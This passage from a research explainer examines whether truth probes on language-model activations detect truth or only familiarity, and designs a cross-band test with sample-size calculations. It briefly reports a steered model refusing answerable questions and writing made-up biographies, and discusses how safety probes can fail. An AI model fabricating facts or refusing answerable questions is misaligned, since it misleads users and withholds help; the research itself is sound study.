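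He also changed the familiarity signal directly in Gemma-4-12B, the only tested model that regularly refused to answer. Shifting the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate on questions about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent but made-up biographies instead.

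## What dataset would tell truth from familiarity?

The dataset would need subjects ranging from very famous to very obscure, a true and a false statement about each, and enough subjects at each level of fame to score a probe at that level. Its builders would first have to decide how to measure familiarity, and every available measure has errors.

### Measuring familiarity

Wikipedia page views are the usual measure of how familiar an entity is, but they count how often people look it up. An earthquake can bring a village a million views without adding anything to the text a model has already trained on.

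Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared page views with direct counts of mentions in the training text. They trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and marked where the text mentions each entity, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They asked their largest model, a billion-parameter one, about subjects of varying popularity. Its accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed page views or the mentions of either one alone. Three small models trained on broader data showed the same pattern.

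Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Popular but Wrong*, using six larger models and questions about films, songs and basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by its links across Wikipedia's language editions. How often the subject and the answer appeared together still correlated most strongly with accuracy.

Wikidata statement counts are easy to obtain, but they measure how much structured data exists about a subject, which may not match how much people have written about it. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) found that in a random sample of Wikipedia subjects, 62% had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more. The sample excluded subjects with fewer than 10 statements or very short articles, so the true share of obscure subjects is larger.

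Their bands also corresponded poorly to how much the models knew. When asked for everything it knew about a subject, GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts in each of the two lower bands and 47% in the top one. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% in all three. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines statement counts with page views and two counts of links between entities, and notes that some of these predict a model's accuracy better than others. Combining them may average out some errors, but none of the four measures how often an entity is mentioned in training text.

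Counting mentions in the training data is the most direct method, but it only works when the developer has published the data. Simple text searches can also match the wrong entity, since "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for exact names, 84% of the passages they checked at the greatest search depth were about the right entity. A looser search that ignored capital letters and included nicknames was right only 27% of the time, compared with more than 97% for their own index.

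Building the index took five days on eight high-end processors. The indexed text was about 0.09% as long as the training data of OLMo-2, a larger open model. At that rate, the same machines would need about 15 years to index all of OLMo-2's data. Researchers could index a sample instead, but a sample is least reliable for rare subjects.

The model's own token probabilities need no outside data, but they reflect what the model has learned, including its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 0.95. For obscure subjects, the correct answer had a median rank of 16 among the possible next tokens in Qwen-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B. A researcher who sorted subjects by the probability of the model's answer would therefore put some obscure subjects among the familiar ones. Ni and colleagues also asked models to estimate popularity.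 These estimates helped predict which answers were correct, but less than outside counts did.

How many subjects count as famous also depends on the measure. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted entities by popularity and divided the total popularity into thirds. The few entities that account for the first third are the head, those that account for the second are the torso, and the rest are the tail. The researchers measured popularity by the number of votes on IMDb for films, and by the number of recorded facts for entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The table compares their bands with Giordano and Razniewski's and with bands based on Gottesman and colleagues' hyperlink counts.

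| Measure | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for IMDb titles | 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.94% |
| Facts about DBpedia entities | 1.3% | 15.8% | 82.9% |
| Hyperlinks to Wikipedia entities | 0.3% (more than 1,000) | 3.3% (101 to 1,000) | 96.4% (100 or fewer) |
| Wikidata statements | 5% (50 or more) | 33% (20 to 49) | 62% (fewer than 20) |

Gottesman and colleagues put 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities in the torso and tail. A single tail band would mix fairly well-documented subjects with ones that appear only once, so a test of obscure subjects needs to divide the tail into several bands.

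### The cross-band test

Training a probe at one level of familiarity and testing it at the others would show directly whether it depends on familiar subjects. One version of the test would have seven steps:

1. Choose one relation, such as which country a town is in.
2. Choose pairs of countries that share a language and appear about equally often in the training text. Argentina and Chile might be one pair.
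3. Sort the towns into five bands by the number of training passages that mention them, and take the same number from each country in every band.
4. Write one true and one false statement about each town, using the other country in the pair for the false one.
5. Train a separate probe on each band, with the same number of statements each time.
6. Test every probe on new towns from all five bands, and report accuracy and AUROC for each of the 25 combinations.
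7. Train a baseline classifier that sees only counts: how often the text mentions the town, how often it mentions the country, and how often the two appear together.

Pairing the countries means that "Chile" ends as many true statements as false ones in every band, so the country's name doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Town names in both countries are mostly Spanish, which limits the clues from spelling. The false country is also plausible, which most randomly chosen countries would not be. The countries are the same in every band, so only the towns become less familiar.

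*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) provides a program that could help with the selection by drawing entities from Wikipedia and Wikidata by type, location and popularity. The paper's own dataset of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models would be less suitable for this test, because many rivers cross borders and the names of disasters and cars often include the place or the manufacturer. But the dataset includes Chinese names where they exist, so it could help researchers find places that are obscure in English but familiar in Chinese.

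The baseline is necessary because balanced pairs do not remove association, so the counts alone may separate many true statements from false ones. Ni and colleagues ran a similar test on models' own answers. A classifier given only the number of times the subject and the model's answer appeared together correctly classified 87.6% of answers as right or wrong for film directors and 87.3% for singers, but 62.0% for basketball players' birthplaces. Players and their birthplaces rarely appear in the same article, so the counts give the classifier little information.

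The baseline would probably do worse on obscure towns for the same reason. A probe's 85% accuracy on obscure towns, where the baseline reached 60%, would be stronger evidence of truth detection than 90% accuracy on famous towns, where the baseline reached 88%. Negated versions of the statements would provide a second check on association.

The results for obscure towns would distinguish several kinds of failure:

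| Probe trained on famous towns | Probe trained on obscure towns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy and AUROC | High accuracy and AUROC | The probe works at both levels of familiarity |
| Low accuracy, high AUROC | High accuracy and AUROC | The threshold for famous towns does not suit obscure ones |
| Low AUROC | High AUROC | The activations contain a usable signal, but training on famous towns did not find it |
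| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | This layer has no clear linear signal, perhaps because the model does not know the facts |

If a probe trained on obscure towns works on famous ones, but one trained on famous towns fails on obscure ones, the second probe probably relied on an extra clue in the famous towns, such as a strong association. Researchers should run this comparison at every layer, because Poulis and colleagues found that transfer can vary between layers.

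### How many statements each band needs

For n independent statements and an accuracy of p, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 800 statements in each band, it is 1.06 percentage points at an accuracy of 90% and 1.26 points at 85%. The standard error of the difference between the bands is

√(1.06² + 1.26²) = 1.65 points

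so a gap of 5 points is about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

But 800 statements in balanced pairs cover only 400 towns, and the two results for a town are not independent. If a model has learned the wrong country for a town, a probe may get both statements wrong. In the extreme case, the probe gets either both statements right or both wrong for every town. The 800 statements then carry no more information than 400, the standard error of the difference rises to 2.33 points, and the gap is only 2.1 standard errors.

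Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. If an unfamiliar name lowers the scores of both statements about a town, the probe may reject the true one but will still correctly reject the false one. If the probe never gets both statements about a town wrong, the standard error falls to 1.52 points and the gap is 3.3 standard errors. Researchers do not need to know in advance which case applies, because they can calculate the standard error from the results for whole towns instead of single statements.

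Five bands also give 20 ways to train a probe on one band and test it on another. If researchers treated any difference of at least two standard errors as real, they could expect about one false alarm among the 20 even if familiarity made no difference. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce the expected number to about 0.05.

Detecting smaller effects would require far more towns. For a gap between 90% and 88% to reach three standard errors, each band would need about 4,400 independent statements, or roughly 2,200 towns, for testing alone. Marks and Tegmark's selection rules left only 748 cities worldwide. The supply of famous towns would limit the test, since obscure ones are plentiful.

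### Facts the model does not know

A model will know fewer facts about obscure towns, and researchers have to decide what to do with the facts it does not know. If they keep them, a good probe can appear to fail. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a band, and a probe judges those facts perfectly but can only guess at the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

If the model knows 95% of the facts about famous towns and 20% of those about obscure ones, the probe's accuracy falls from 97.5% on the famous towns to 60% on the obscure ones, entirely because the model knows less about the obscure towns.

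Removing the unknown facts avoids this problem but brings back the bias towards familiar subjects. If each band started with 400 towns, 380 famous ones and only 80 obscure ones would remain, and those 80 would probably be the ones with the most mentions or the most revealing names. With only 160 statements about obscure towns, the standard error at 85% accuracy would be 2.8 points, more than twice as large as before.

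Reporting results both with and without the unknown facts would show more than either version alone:

| | Share of facts the model knows | Accuracy on known facts | Accuracy on unknown facts | Accuracy on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good probe, uninformed model | 40% | 95% | 50% | 68% |
| Poor probe, informed model | 90% | 70% | 50% | 68% |

The overall accuracy is the same in both rows, but the first probe works well whenever the model knows the answer.

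This remedy depends on a good test of knowledge. The sycophancy dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* includes only pairs in which a small model judged both statements correctly. A model that answered at random would judge both correctly a quarter of the time, but only about 12% of the pairs remained. The small model could do worse than chance if it says "yes" too often, but some of the remaining pairs could still be lucky guesses.

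Asking the model to name the town's country, in several wordings, would make it less likely to answer correctly by luck. It would also make the selection less circular. A model's yes-or-no verdict on a statement may depend on the same signal that the probe reads, so keeping only the statements that the model judges correctly could favour those on which the probe succeeds. The plausibility filter that Servedio and colleagues used avoids yes-or-no questions, but it can accept a fact because its object is common.

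The knowledge test should cover famous subjects too. Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions from templates and told models they could answer "unsure". In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of the questions about the most popular entities (the "head"), 33% about the middle group (the "torso") and 19% about the least popular (the "tail"). Newer models know more, but the results show that fame and knowledge are separate enough for researchers to compare known facts about famous and obscure subjects.

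### Teaching a model the facts

Researchers can control familiarity directly by inventing facts and deciding how often a model sees them. The facts could come from Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, who built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents and 161,000 facts. One collection uses real names from Wikidata and the other replaces them with invented ones. Toronto becomes Metrovale, for example, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The structure of the facts stays the same, so the difference

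performance with real names − performance with invented names

estimates how much a model gains from what it already knows about the real entities.

To test a truth probe, researchers could assign each invented town at random to appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 training documents. Random assignment would make the groups alike, on average, in spelling, country and everything else except frequency. The researchers would then train a model on the documents, check which facts it had learned, and run the cross-band test on those facts.

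Testing a probe on the invented towns before this training would also provide a control. The model would have no information yet about which country each town belongs to, so the probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on balanced pairs. A clearly higher score would mean that the names or the wording contain a clue.

Gottesman and colleagues' models would be a practical starting point because their training text is fully indexed. Their results also show why the knowledge check is necessary. Between one checkpoint and the next, their largest model learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

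However, results from small models may not hold for large ones. Repeating documents about an invented town is also different from ordinary fame. Paris appears in novels, timetables and news reports, and a model connects it with thousands of other things. The experiment would show the effect of changing frequency alone, so it would complement the test on real towns but could not replace it.

### Which parts researchers have already run

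*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* comes closest to the full test. Its balanced pairs cover subjects at every level of fame, but its published scores combine all the levels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise combine their scores for large and smaller cities.

Other studies have each run one part of this on models' own answers. Ni and colleagues tested the count-based baseline, and Zhang and colleagues reported AUROC by popularity, although their labels measured consistency instead of truth. Sun and colleagues, Braslavski and colleagues, and Giordano and Razniewski measured what models could state about subjects of varying popularity, but did not train truth probes.

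None of these studies trained a truth probe on one band of fame and tested it on another in both directions. A simpler first step, which would need no new data, is to measure accuracy at each level of fame in the test set from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. That set has 36,000 statements, or about 3,600 per level if the ten levels are equally represented. At 90% accuracy, and treating the statements as independent, the standard error for each level would be only half a percentage point.
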